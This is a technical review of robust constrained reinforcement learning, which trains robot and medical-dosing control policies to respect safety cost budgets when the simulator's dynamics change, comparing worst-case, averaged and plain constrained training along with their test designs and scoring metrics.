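# Training Constrained Control Policies That Stay Safe When the Dynamics Change

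## Safety constraints, changed dynamics and the ways to train for both

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, adjusting it to increase a reward that scores the outcomes of its actions. For robots and other machines, this training usually takes place in a physics simulator, because real hardware is slow to run and easy to break. At deployment, the controller must respect the real machine's limits, such as those on joint speeds or contact forces, even though the machine's masses, lengths and friction differ from the simulated ones. Safe reinforcement learning addresses the limits, and robust reinforcement learning addresses the differences. Because a controller can learn to keep a limit on one machine and break it on a slightly different one, researchers in deep reinforcement learning began to combine the two approaches around 2020.

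Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, for example, tested a controller on a simulated two-legged walker in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. The walker comes from the Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) suite, a set of simulated control tasks with built-in safety constraints and adjustable physics, which Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) describe in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. The controller had to make the figure walk while keeping its joints below a speed limit, with violations in at most a tenth of the time steps on average. The torso is 0.3 long in the nominal environment, the unaltered simulator, and the team stretched it to lengths between 0.42 and 0.57 for testing. The controller still sends the same torques for the same sensor readings,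 but those torques now move a longer body.

Such a change to the physics is called a perturbation, and deploying a controller under physics that differ from those in training is called model misspecification. To measure the effect, Mankowitz and colleagues trained controllers that stayed within their limits in the nominal environment, then altered one physical property at a time. As the alteration grew, reward fell and violations rose for the walker, for a four-legged robot and for a cart that swings up a pole.

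### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition model p, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the walker, the state is a list of 18 numbers describing the body's pose and motion, and the action is a list of six numbers that drive the joints. The transition model p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The transition model contains all the physics, so a longer torso changes only p.

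A policy π is the controller, written as a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Its quality is the discounted return, the expected sum of rewards with later rewards counting for less:

J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Mankowitz and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which gives a reward 100 steps ahead about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

Safety enters through a second signal, the cost c(s, a). In the version of the walker task that Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) use in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, the cost is 1 at every step on which some joint exceeds the speed limit and 0 otherwise. Summing discounted costs in the same way as rewards gives J_c(π). With a budget d, the most expected cost that the designer will accept, the task becomes a constrained MDP:

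maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Solving this in the nominal environment alone is plain constrained training.

Comparing papers can be confusing because the definitions use discounted sums, but the experiments usually report undiscounted ones. Take a walker that breaks its speed limit on a tenth of all steps, evenly spread. Its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is about 10, its average cost per step is 0.1, and its total cost over an episode of 1,000 steps is 100. Mankowitz and colleagues state the walker's budget as 0.1 and Queeney and colleagues state theirs as 100, but both budgets allow violations on a tenth of steps.

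Most methods handle the constraint by turning it into a penalty. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where the Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price on cost. Training alternates between two moves. With λ fixed, the algorithm improves the policy on the combined signal r − λc. With the policy fixed, it changes λ in proportion to J_c(π) − d and never lets it drop below zero. A policy that overspends therefore faces a rising price, and a policy with budget to spare faces a falling one. The budget d plays no part in the first move, since it only shifts the objective by a constant. It matters when λ changes, and an error in the cost estimate at that point misdirects the whole procedure.

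In the ordinary constrained problem, the Lagrangian form has the same optimal value as the original problem if at least one policy stays strictly under budget (Slater's condition), as *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) restates. The two values can differ when the constraint must hold under many transition models.

### How an actor-critic learns

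The learning algorithm must estimate J_r and J_c from experience. An actor-critic does this with separate neural networks. The actor is the policy. One critic estimates Q_r(s, a), the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A second critic estimates Q_c(s, a), the corresponding expected discounted cost.

Critics learn from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, by which the value of acting now equals the immediate signal plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. After each recorded step from s to s′, the algorithm computes a target for each critic:

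reward target = r + γQ_r(s′, π(s′))

cost target = c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′))

It then moves the critic's prediction for (s, a) towards the target. Suppose a joint exceeds its limit on this step, so c = 1, and the cost critic predicts a further cost of 40 from the next state. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6. If the critic had predicted 38 for the current state and action, training raises the prediction. Over many steps, this passes information about violations from the states where they happen back to the actions that led there. Meanwhile, the actor shifts towards actions with a higher Q_r − λQ_c.

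Both algorithms that Mankowitz and colleagues build on, D4PG and DMPO, follow this scheme, although their critics predict a distribution of returns instead of a single number. The physics affects a target only through the next state s′. This matters for robustness because a method can train for other physics by replacing the observed s′ in the target, without running the policy on another machine.

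### Uncertainty sets and the robust problem

To train for changed dynamics, the designer first chooses the uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains the transition models under which the policy should still work. The set can be a short list, such as the walker torso lengths of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 that Mankowitz and colleagues use in training. The set can also be a ball containing every transition model within some distance of the nominal one, whether or not any physical parameter would produce it.

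Writing J_r(π, p) and J_c(π, p) for return and cost under model p, the robust constrained problem is

maximize over π: inf over p in 𝒫 of J_r(π, p)

subject to: sup over p in 𝒫 of J_c(π, p) ≤ d

Here inf and sup stand for the lowest and highest values over the set. Queeney and colleagues remark that a policy that solves this problem meets the budget under every model in 𝒫 and has the best worst-case reward among all such policies. This guarantee covers only the models in 𝒫. The stretched torsos in the walker test, from 0.42 upwards, all lie outside the range of 0.30 to 0.34, so whether a policy succeeds on them has to be tested.

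The model with the lowest reward need not be the one with the highest cost. A very long torso might make the walker fall early and earn little, while a moderately long one might keep it upright but make its joints move fast. The robust problem finds each worst case separately, so its Lagrangian can combine a reward and a cost that no single machine would produce together. In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) pointed out that one trajectory generates both signals in reality. They proposed evaluating both under either the worst-reward model or the worst-cost model, whichever matters more to the designer. This takes less computation and is more realistic. However, a designer who picks the worst-reward model may underestimate the worst cost, so separate treatment seems better for a safety constraint.

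Computing the worst case over whole trajectories is hard, and nearly all of this literature makes it manageable with one assumption. Under rectangularity, the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each state and action. The usual way to picture it is a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent who may pick a different transition model at every state and action. The worst case then breaks up into one small problem per step, and each fits inside a Bellman target:

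robust reward target = r + γ × (lowest expected value of s′ over 𝒫(s, a))

robust cost target = c + γ × (highest expected cost from s′ over 𝒫(s, a))

With exact calculation over a finite set of states, repeating these updates converges to the true worst-case values. Grand-Clément (2026) explains why in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. For a fixed policy, finding the worst case is itself an ordinary MDP in which the "actions" are transition models. Standard solution methods apply because the transition model can be chosen independently in each state, just as a policy's action can. Without rectangularity, these choices are no longer independent, and evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. The best policy may also need to remember the past instead of reacting only to the current state.

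Real physical parameters do not satisfy the rectangularity assumption. Under Grand-Clément's quick visual check, no single parameter may appear in the transitions out of two different states. Torso length appears in the transitions out of every state, so a rectangular set built from three torso lengths also contains walkers whose torso changes length mid-stride.

For example, suppose that over an episode a policy incurs a cost of 60 while pushing off and 10 while landing if the torso is short, and the reverse if it is long. The total is 70 for either walker. But the rectangular set also allows a torso that is short at every push-off and long at every landing, which brings the total to 120. With a budget of 100, the policy therefore meets the constraint on both walkers that could exist but fails against the rectangular set. The error is on the cautious side, because the rectangular set still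 includes every constant torso length on the list, so a policy that meets the budget against the whole set meets it for each of them. However, the policy may earn less reward because it also has to guard against a body that nobody can build.

### One policy in three simulators

The main approaches differ in which cost figure training compares with the budget. For example, a policy might have an expected cost of 60 in the nominal simulator, 90 in a second simulator and 130 in a third, with a budget of 100.

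| Kind of training | Cost it looks at | Against a budget of 100 | Next change to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain constrained | 60, in the nominal environment | passes with 40 to spare | down |
| Soft-robust or domain-randomized | 93.3, the average | passes with 6.7 to spare | down, slowly |
| Worst-case | 130, the highest | fails by 30 | up |

Plain constrained training uses no information about the second and third simulators, and it can raise costs there. Because the policy's cost in the nominal environment is 40 below the limit and the penalty on cost is falling, the policy can gain more reward by moving its joints faster, and its nominal cost will tend to climb towards 100. If costs in the other simulators rise too, the cost in the third will end up well above 130.

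Averaging takes the other two simulators into account, but low costs in the good ones can offset a high cost in the bad one. Had the cost in the third simulator been 150, the average would have been exactly 100 and the policy would still have passed. Whether the policy passes also depends on how often each simulator is used. If the third accounts for half of the training episodes and the others for a quarter each, the average rises to 102.5 and the same policy fails. Whoever chooses the distribution of simulators therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, how much a rare but dangerous machine counts.

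Domain randomization and soft-robust training share this averaged objective. Domain randomization collects training episodes in simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, so it averages over episodes. Soft-robust training averages over the uncertainty set. An actor-critic can do this inside the Bellman target by taking the mean value over several possible next states. A worst-case method would instead take the lowest value for reward and the highest for cost. Because both kinds of training average, Queeney and colleagues treat domain randomization as a soft-robust method. The two can still behave differently, because an episode of domain randomization keeps one set of physical parameters throughout and visits the states those parameters lead to, whereas a method that changes only the target may gather all of its experience in the nominal environment.

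Of these methods, only worst-case training detects a problem with this policy. It will raise λ until the cost in the third simulator falls to 100, and the policy will probably have to walk more slowly or carefully everywhere, including in the nominal environment, where a cost of 60 was already acceptable. If no policy can meet the budget in one of the simulators in the set, the problem has no solution. With a rectangular set, the estimated cost may exceed 130, because the worst case can combine transitions from all three simulators within an episode. Designers can also apply the worst case to cost alone and leave reward at its nominal value, as in a variant defined by Mankowitz and colleagues.

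None of the three figures determines a policy's cost in a fourth simulator that was not used in training. A policy with a worst-case cost of 100 across the training simulators has more room for error there than one with an average cost of 100, provided that the new simulator resembles the training ones. Experiments are needed to measure how much more room it has in practice.

### What "safe" means here

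In all these formulations, a policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within the budget. Queeney and colleagues adopt this definition explicitly and distinguish it from control-theoretic methods that aim to keep a system out of a set of unsafe states. The definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "safe", because a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as Tomashevskiy (2026) observes in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the walker has a cost of 50 in nine episodes out of ten and 500 in the tenth. Its expected cost is 95, which is within a budget of 100, but in one episode out of ten its joints exceed the limit half of the time.

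The worst case in the robust constraint is a supremum over transition models, and the cost under each model is still an average over episodes. A policy that satisfies the constraint therefore has an acceptable average cost under the least favourable model, but individual episodes under that model may have very high cost.

A cost of 0 or 1 also doesn't show how severe a violation is, since a joint slightly over its speed limit counts the same as one at three times the limit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that for some systems a single large violation is catastrophic even if the cumulative cost is small, so they constrain the peak cost along a trajectory instead of the total. Their argument holds for a collision or a fall onto a person. A budget on total cost suits harm that accumulates, such as wear on a joint or heat in a motor, and joint speed in the walker task arguably causes this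 kind of harm. Most of the evidence on constrained policies under changed dynamics also uses total cost, so a report that a method "satisfied the constraint" in a test environment normally means that an average was below a threshold.

### Where the formulation comes from

Researchers studied constrained MDPs and robust MDPs long before deep learning. Two papers from October 2020 combined them into the robust constrained MDP, and Queeney and colleagues credit the framework to both papers.

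Russel and colleagues, at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, argued that safety-critical policies transferred from simulation to reality should come with guarantees, which domain randomization doesn't offer. Their uncertainty set is a ball around a transition model estimated from data, with a radius that shrinks as the number of observed transitions grows. They wrote the Lagrangian with a worst-case return and a worst-case constraint cost, and derived a policy-gradient algorithm from it. The paper contributes a problem statement and a first approach to it, but little evidence. Its only experiment is an inventory-management problem with discrete states, and the results cover the distribution of returns but not the constraint cost. They left continuous domains to later work, and their formula for the radius depends on the number of states, which is infinite for a walker.

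Mankowitz and colleagues applied the same idea to continuous control with deep networks. To their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated how model misspecification affects a policy's ability to satisfy constraints at test time. They proved that the worst-case updates for reward and cost each converge when the set of states is finite and λ stays fixed. They then built the updates into the critics of D4PG and DMPO and tested the resulting policies on six tasks with the cart, the four-legged robot and the walker. The convergence proof does not extend to neural networks trained while λ changes, so the evidence that the method works in continuous control comes from those tests.

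*Fuz-RL* (2026) still uses this formulation. It aims to maximize the lowest return while keeping the highest cost within a budget, both taken over a rectangular set of all transition models within a fixed distance of the nominal one.

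## Setting up the test and measuring a plain constrained policy

A policy's score on dynamics it was not trained on depends on the experimenter's choice of task, constraint, strictness of the limit, budget, physical property to alter, and values of that property for training and testing. Two groups used the same simulator suite but made these choices differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

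### Tasks, limits and the safety coefficient

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built the RWRL suite on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and tasks. The constraints they added mostly keep a machine from damaging itself. Three of the suite's bodies are relevant here.

| Body | Available constraints | Adjustable physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (a cart that balances or swings up a pole) | cart position; cart acceleration; pole speed near upright | pole length, pole mass, joint damping, slider damping |
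| Walker (two legs) | joint angles; joint speeds; dangerous falls; upright torso | thigh length, torso length, joint damping, contact friction |
| Quadruped (four legs) | joint angles; joint speeds; upright body; force on the feet | shin length, torso density, joint damping, contact friction |

Each constraint is a yes-or-no condition checked at every time step. The pole-speed constraint, for example, applies only when the pole is close to upright, so the pole may swing quickly lower down. By default, the suite adds the results to the policy's observations, which lets the policy react to the limits it is breaking.

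The safety coefficient, a number between 0 and 1, scales the limits. At 1, the suite's basic limits apply. Lower values tighten them, and 0 probably makes the task unsolvable. For the walker, the coefficient determines how fast a joint may turn before the step counts as a violation, and the budget determines how many violations are acceptable. Lowering either one makes the task harder, so a budget is hard to interpret without its coefficient.

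### Two test designs

Mankowitz and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.3 for all six tasks. They chose a separate budget for each body, at a level where their algorithms could both solve the task and meet the constraint. The budgets are 0.115 violations per step for the cartpole, 0.1 for the walker and 0.7 for the quadruped. With a yes-or-no cost, the quadruped can have a joint out of range on 70% of steps and still count as safe.

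*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses the second design, which fixes the budget at 100 violations per 1,000-step episode and adjusts the coefficient instead. For each of five tasks, Queeney and Benosman trained policies at coefficients of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. They kept the lowest coefficient at which a constrained algorithm earned as much reward as an unconstrained one. In the two running tasks the constrained algorithm always earned less, so they chose the coefficient with the smallest gap. This procedure gives strict limits that reduce reward only slightly in the nominal environment.

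The designs differ most for the walking quadruped, where both use the joint-angle constraint. Mankowitz and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.3 and a budget of 0.7, while Queeney and Benosman use 0.15 and 0.1. The robot in the first design therefore has a looser limit and is allowed to break it seven times as often.

The groups also change the physics differently. Mankowitz and colleagues give each robust method three values of one physical property for training, including the nominal value, and test on nine or ten others. They chose these values by hand and describe this as common practice. The table below separates the held-out values inside the training range from those outside it.

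| Body and property | Training values (nominal first) | Held-out values inside the trained range | Held-out values outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, joint damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | four, from 0.0025 to 0.009 | five, from 0.015 to 0.035 |
| Cartpole, slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | four, from 1.0 to 1.8 | five, from 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Cartpole, pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | four, from 0.15 to 0.45 | five: 0.05, and four from 0.55 to 0.8 |
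| Quadruped, shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | none | ten, from 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | four, from 0.175 to 0.21 | five, from 0.148 to 0.165 |
| Walker, torso length | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | none | nine, from 0.42 to 0.57 |

Queeney and Benosman instead train most of their policies only at the nominal value and test them over a range centred on it. The exception is domain randomization, which draws its training simulators from the middle half of the test range. Queeney and colleagues later reused the same tasks and ranges.

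| Task | Constraint | Coefficient | Altered property | Nominal value | Test range | Range for domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | cart position | 0.30 | pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.875–1.125 |
| Walker walk | joint speed | 0.25 | torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Walker run | joint speed | 0.30 | torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.20–0.40 |
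| Quadruped walk | joint angle | 0.15 | torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 | 750–1,250 |
| Quadruped run | joint angle | 0.30 | torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 | 750–1,250 |

For policies trained with domain randomization, only the outer half of each range is held out. Queeney and Benosman also tested a second version of domain randomization, which imitates a designer who guesses wrong about what will change. It randomizes pole mass (0.05 to 0.15) or ground friction (0.4 to 1.0 for the walker, 1.0 to 2.0 for the quadruped) during training, while the test still varies length or density.

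A range centred on the nominal value includes changes in both directions, some of which may make the constraint easier to meet. Mankowitz and colleagues test changes almost entirely in one direction. Only one of their 55 held-out values, a pole mass of 0.05, is on the opposite side of the nominal value from the training perturbations.

These ranges have no standard size either. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues defined four levels of difficulty for changes in pole length, with ranges from 0.9–1.1 up to 0.3–3.0. Queeney and Benosman used 0.75–1.25, which falls between the two mildest levels.

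### Interpolation and extrapolation

In Mankowitz and colleagues' design, 16 of the 55 held-out values lie inside the trained range, so a robust policy only has to interpolate there. The other 39 require extrapolation, including every shin length for the quadruped and every torso length for the walker.

Some test values are much further outside the trained range than others. The highest slider damping tested, 2.6, is 0.7 above a trained range that is 1.9 wide. Even the shortest torso tested, 0.42, is 0.08 above its trained range, twice that range's width of 0.04, and the longest is almost six widths above it. Success with slider damping is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle the new torso lengths, even though both count as held-out dynamics.

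A single average over all 55 values would hide this difference. If a method exceeds its budget by 0.02 on the values inside the trained range and by 0.14 on those outside, its average excess is about 0.105, close to the outside figure because most of the test values are outside the range. The same policy would have a different average on a different set of test values.

A plain constrained policy trains on a single value, so all 55 test values are extrapolations for it. Inside its training range, a robust method has an advantage over the plain policy because it has trained on simulators on both sides of the test value. That advantage is useful if the designer knows roughly what will change. Values outside the range better test whether the method also copes with changes the designer did not foresee.

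### Scoring a policy

Mankowitz and colleagues score a policy with three numbers. The return R is the total reward in an episode, at most 1,000 in these tasks. Overshoot compares the average cost per step, J_c, with the budget d:

overshoot = max(0, J_c − d)

The penalized return combines the two:

penalized return = R − 1,000 × overshoot

Since 1,000 is also the highest possible return, an overshoot of 0.1 cancels a tenth of the maximum return. A policy gets no credit for keeping its cost below the budget, so with a budget of 0.1, policies with costs of 0.01 and 0.099 both have an overshoot of zero.

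Queeney and Benosman report the safe share, which is the percentage of policy and test environment pairs, across all tasks, where the policy's cost is within budget. This measure doesn't account for how far a policy exceeds the budget.

Each of these measures can favour a different policy. The example below has a budget of 0.1 and four test environments. For simplicity, the return is the same in each environment.

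| Policy | Cost per step in the four environments | Return | Average overshoot | Penalized return | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 700 | **0.02** | 680 | 0% |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 | 750 | 0.10 | 650 | **75%** |
| C | 0.05, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 900 | 0.075 | **825** | 25% |

Policy A exceeds the budget in every environment, but never by much, so it has the lowest overshoot. Policy B meets the budget in three of the four environments and has the highest safe share, but in the fourth it breaks the limit on half of all steps. Policy C has the highest penalized return because its extra reward outweighs the penalty for its violations at the chosen weight of 1,000. That weight is a convention, and policy A would come first with a weight above about 3,600.

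An average over environments hides policy B's bad result. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 forerunner of the suite, instead records the worst reward over a sample of perturbations and counts violations separately for each constraint. Similarly ranking the policies by their worst cost would put B last, at 0.50, compared with 0.20 for C and 0.12 for A. For a safety constraint, the worst cost seems at least as informative as the average, and reporting both requires no extra runs.

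Averaging over training runs can also hide failures. Deep reinforcement learning produces different policies from different random seeds, and both groups train five per task. If one policy has a cost of 0.02 and another 0.18, their mean cost equals the limit of 0.10, so the overshoot computed from that mean is zero. Computing each policy's overshoot first and then averaging gives 0.04, and the safe share is 50%.

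Queeney and Benosman also report reward and cost relative to plain constrained training in the same task and test environment. A normalized cost of 0.5 means half the baseline's cost on average. This puts easy and hard environments on one scale, but the ratio can be large where the baseline cost is small. Suppose the baseline has 10 violations in one environment and 300 in another, and a new method has 30 and 60. The ratios are 3 and 0.2, which average 1.6, even though total violations fell from 310 to 90.

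Finally, each pass-or-fail decision depends on a small sample, since both papers by Queeney and co-authors run each policy for ten episodes per test environment. Suppose a policy has a cost of 500 in a random 10% of episodes and 50 in the rest. Its expected cost of 95 is within a budget of 100, but it fails if two or more of the ten episodes are bad, which happens about 26% of the time. If 15% of episodes are bad instead, the expected cost is 117.5, so the policy is unsafe, but it still passes about 54% of the time. These errors partly cancel over many policies and environments, so the safe share is more reliable than the result for any single policy.

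### A plain constrained policy on altered robots

The natural first test is to train a plain constrained policy, freeze it, and run it on simulators with altered dynamics. This shows whether the policy stays safe when the dynamics change and gives a baseline for the robust methods.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had already done this for reward alone. They trained a policy with D4PG in the unaltered environments and then varied each adjustable property in turn. The policy failed completely in many cases.

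Mankowitz and colleagues added a constraint to this exercise in the study where they saw reward fall and violations rise on altered robots. The study covered ten tasks and used C-D4PG, a version of D4PG with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. They recorded return, penalized return and overshoot at each value of the altered property.

These results appear as curves without a summary number, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A later comparison of methods on the six main tasks gives a rough idea of the size. Plain constrained policies there had an average overshoot of 0.18 with D4PG and 0.19 with DMPO. For a walker with a budget of 0.1, an overshoot of 0.18 would mean breaking the speed limit on 28% of steps instead of the permitted 10%.

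Queeney and colleagues report results for two ways of enforcing the constraint. The first, CRPO, updates the policy to reduce cost when the current cost estimate exceeds the budget and to increase reward otherwise. The second uses a Lagrange multiplier.

| Plain constrained training with | Within budget during nominal training | Within budget in the test environments |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 97% of the time | 51% of policies |
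| Lagrange multiplier | 85% of the time | 62% of policies |

The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the first covers all of training and the second only the finished policies. Still, the drop is large for both algorithms, and the one with the better record in the nominal environment did worse in the altered ones, so a good safety record in the training simulator is a poor guide to safety elsewhere. Queeney and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian version may have done better in the altered environments because it did more unsafe exploration during training.

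The safe share of 51% does not measure how badly the other policies failed. Plain constrained training lets cost climb towards the budget, so a policy may commit 99 of the 100 violations allowed and fail after any change that adds two more. Some of the failures may therefore be slight, and a designer could prevent those by training with a smaller budget than the real one. Large overshoots, like the average of 0.18 mentioned above, need a bigger correction.

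### The same test between patients

In these robot tests, the experimenter changes one parameter at a time. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies a case where many parameters change together because the policy moves from one patient to another. The tests use a simulator of diabetes management. At each five-minute step, the policy recommends a dose of insulin, an amount of carbohydrate, both or neither, and a system of differential equations computes how the patient's blood glucose responds.

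The simulated patients differ in weight, insulin sensitivity, and how quickly they absorb food and clear insulin. The policy observes glucose readings, recent doses, and recent meals, but not these traits. The cost signal penalizes glucose that is too low or too high, and it penalizes severe lows most heavily because they are the more immediate danger.

Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on three conditions (type 1 diabetes, and type 2 with and without an insulin pump) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, they trained on a single patient because individual medical data is scarce. They then tested the policies, without further training, on nine other patients. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven. They also report seven-day results for the training patient, so the longer episodes should not explain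 the difference between patients.

They report clinical outcomes instead of comparing cost with a budget. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the risk index is a score that rises with dangerous lows and highs. Their example safety requirements are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Seven of the eight algorithms | Training patient | Unseen patients |
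|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 82.8–89.4% | 74.1–77.7% |
| Risk index | 3.3–4.8 | 5.7–6.6 |

On average, these seven algorithms met both requirements for the training patient but failed both for the unseen patients. Time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, was already unsafe for the training patient, keeping them in range only 37% of the time.

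The choice of algorithm mattered less than the change of patient. The seven algorithms were within seven points of each other on the training patient and within four on the new ones, and none avoided the drop. A drop across all seven is stronger evidence of a general weakness in plain constrained training than a drop in one would be. The result also extends the finding beyond robots, though only in simulation.

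Part of the gap could arise because the test tasks are harder. If the training patient in a group has glucose that is easy to control, any policy will score worse on the other patients, including one trained specifically for them. Similarly, a walker with a very long torso may be unable to walk within its speed limit under any policy. Training a reference policy directly on each test patient or altered robot would show how much of the gap comes from the change in dynamics and how much from a harder task.

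Kwon and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without changing the trained policy. They added a filter that predicts the glucose level that would follow each of the policy's most likely recommendations and makes the risky ones less probable. With PPO-Lag, a widely used Lagrangian method, the filter raised time in range by 14 points for type 2 patients with a pump but by only about 4 points for those without one. Glucose levels also became more variable in the group without a pump.

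## Training against the worst of several simulators

A plain constrained policy trains in a single simulator, so its critics get no information about how the same action would turn out on a longer or heavier machine. The most direct remedy is to try each action in several simulators and train the critics on the worst outcome. Mankowitz and colleagues built their robust constrained actor-critics this way. The method mainly changes the critics' targets, so it fits many existing algorithms. However, it needs a simulator that can return to an exact state and repeat a step under different physics, which a physical robot cannot do.

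### Recording several next states for one action

During training, the policy acts only in the nominal simulator. At each step, the algorithm also copies the current state into the perturbed simulators, applies the same action and runs each for one step. It then saves a record of the step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience from which the critics learn. The record contains the next states from all the simulators, [s′, s′₁, …, s′_N], instead of the usual single next state. The episode continues from the nominal s′.

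For example, when a walker with a torso of 0.30 reaches some pose, the algorithm also tries the chosen action from that pose with torsos of 0.32 and 0.34. It then records the three slightly different poses that result after one step.

The learner later draws batches of 256 records from the buffer. For each record, it evaluates the reward critic and the cost critic at every next state on the list and computes

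reward target = r + γ × (lowest Q_r over the listed next states)

cost target = c + γ × (highest Q_c over the listed next states)

These are the robust Bellman targets for an uncertainty set with only a few members. The immediate reward and cost come from the nominal step, so the worst case affects only the value of what follows.

The exact robust target is the minimum of the simulators' expected values, whereas this one is the minimum over single sampled next states. The two agree if each simulator is deterministic. With random disturbances, the sampled version is too pessimistic on average. Suppose three identical simulators each lead to a state worth 40 or 50 with equal probability. The expected value is 45 in all three, so the exact minimum is 45. But seven times out of eight, at least one of the three sampled states will be worth 40, so the sampled minimum averages 41.25.

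Errors in the critic can have a similar effect, because the minimum tends to select whichever value the critic has underestimated. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) describes a severe form of this problem in the algorithm of Russel and colleagues. If the critic wrongly rates one state as the worst, the algorithm makes transitions to that state excessively likely from every state. A short list of simulators limits the damage, since a misjudged state matters only where one of the simulators leads to it.

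### The R3C and RC objectives

A designer can apply the worst case to reward, cost or both. Mankowitz and colleagues call the version that applies it to both Robust Return Robust Constraint (R3C). R3C aims to solve the full robust constrained problem, which is to maximize the lowest return over the uncertainty set while keeping the highest cost within the budget.

The Robust Constraint (RC) objective applies the worst case to cost only. With p₀ for the nominal model, it is

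maximize over π: J_r(π, p₀)

subject to: sup over p in 𝒫 of J_c(π, p) ≤ d

Mankowitz and colleagues suggest RC for machines where perturbations are expected to affect the constraint much more than the return. It also suits a designer who would accept a slow robot on altered hardware but not an unsafe one.

They compare these with plain constrained training (C) and with a version (R) that uses the worst-case reward but the nominal cost. R is a useful control because if it reduced violations as much as R3C, the benefit would come from robustness in general and the robust constraint would be unnecessary.

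### Why the estimates converge

The theory describes each target as an operator, a rule that takes a table of values for all states and returns an updated table. For a fixed policy π, R3C uses two operators:

T_inf V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ × inf over p of E_p[V(s′)]

T_sup V_C(s) = c(s, π(s)) + γ × sup over p of E_p[V_C(s′)]

It applies the first operator to the reward values V and the second to the cost values V_C, then combines the results as V − λV_C. RC replaces T_inf with the ordinary operator for the nominal model.

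Each of these operators is a contraction, which means that applying it to two tables brings them closer together. For T_sup, suppose two cost tables differ by at most δ in any state. Under any single transition model, their expected next values also differ by at most δ, because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. The highest expected values over the set therefore differ by at most δ, since under the model that maximizes one table's expected value, the other table's is at most δ lower. The immediate cost is the same for both tables and cancels out, and discounting shrinks the gap to at most γδ.

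With γ = 0.99, a gap of 40 between two tables falls below 0.3 after 500 updates. Every initial guess therefore converges to the same table, which contains the policy's worst-case costs. The proof for T_inf is the same with the signs reversed, and the nominal operator is the special case in which the set has one member. Queeney and colleagues point out that contraction allows an algorithm to learn robust values with standard methods.

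The paper is inconsistent about the combined R3C operator. The main text says that it converges because its two parts do. The appendix says that showing a unique fixed point requires proving that the combined operator is itself a contraction, but gives no such proof. For a fixed policy and a fixed λ, the main text seems to be right. The reward and cost tables do not interact during the updates, so each converges, and therefore V − λV_C does too.

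### A worked target

Suppose a recorded step has an immediate reward of 1 and no immediate cost. The reward critic predicts 50, 44 and 38 at the three next states, starting with the nominal one, and the cost critic predicts 8, 11 and 15 in the same order. The multiplier λ is 2.

R3C uses the lowest reward value, 38, and the highest cost value, 15. The reward target is 1 + 0.99 × 38 = 38.62, and the cost target is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. Subtracting twice the cost target from the reward target gives 38.62 − 2 × 14.85 = 8.92. Plain constrained training uses the nominal values, 50 and 8, and gets 34.66.

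A low target for an action changes the actor's behaviour only if another action has a higher one. Suppose a more careful action is available with the same immediate reward and no immediate cost, and it leads to a reward value of 31 and a cost value of 5 in all three simulators. Because these values are the same in each simulator, its target is 1 + 0.99 × (31 − 10) = 21.79 under every method. The actor therefore chooses the original, bolder action only if its target is above 21.79.

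| Method | Reward value used | Cost value used | Target for the bold action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (nominal values) | 50 | 8 | 34.66 | bold |
| R (worst reward, nominal cost) | 38 | 8 | 22.78 | bold |
| Average reward, average cost | 44 | 11.33 | 22.12 | bold |
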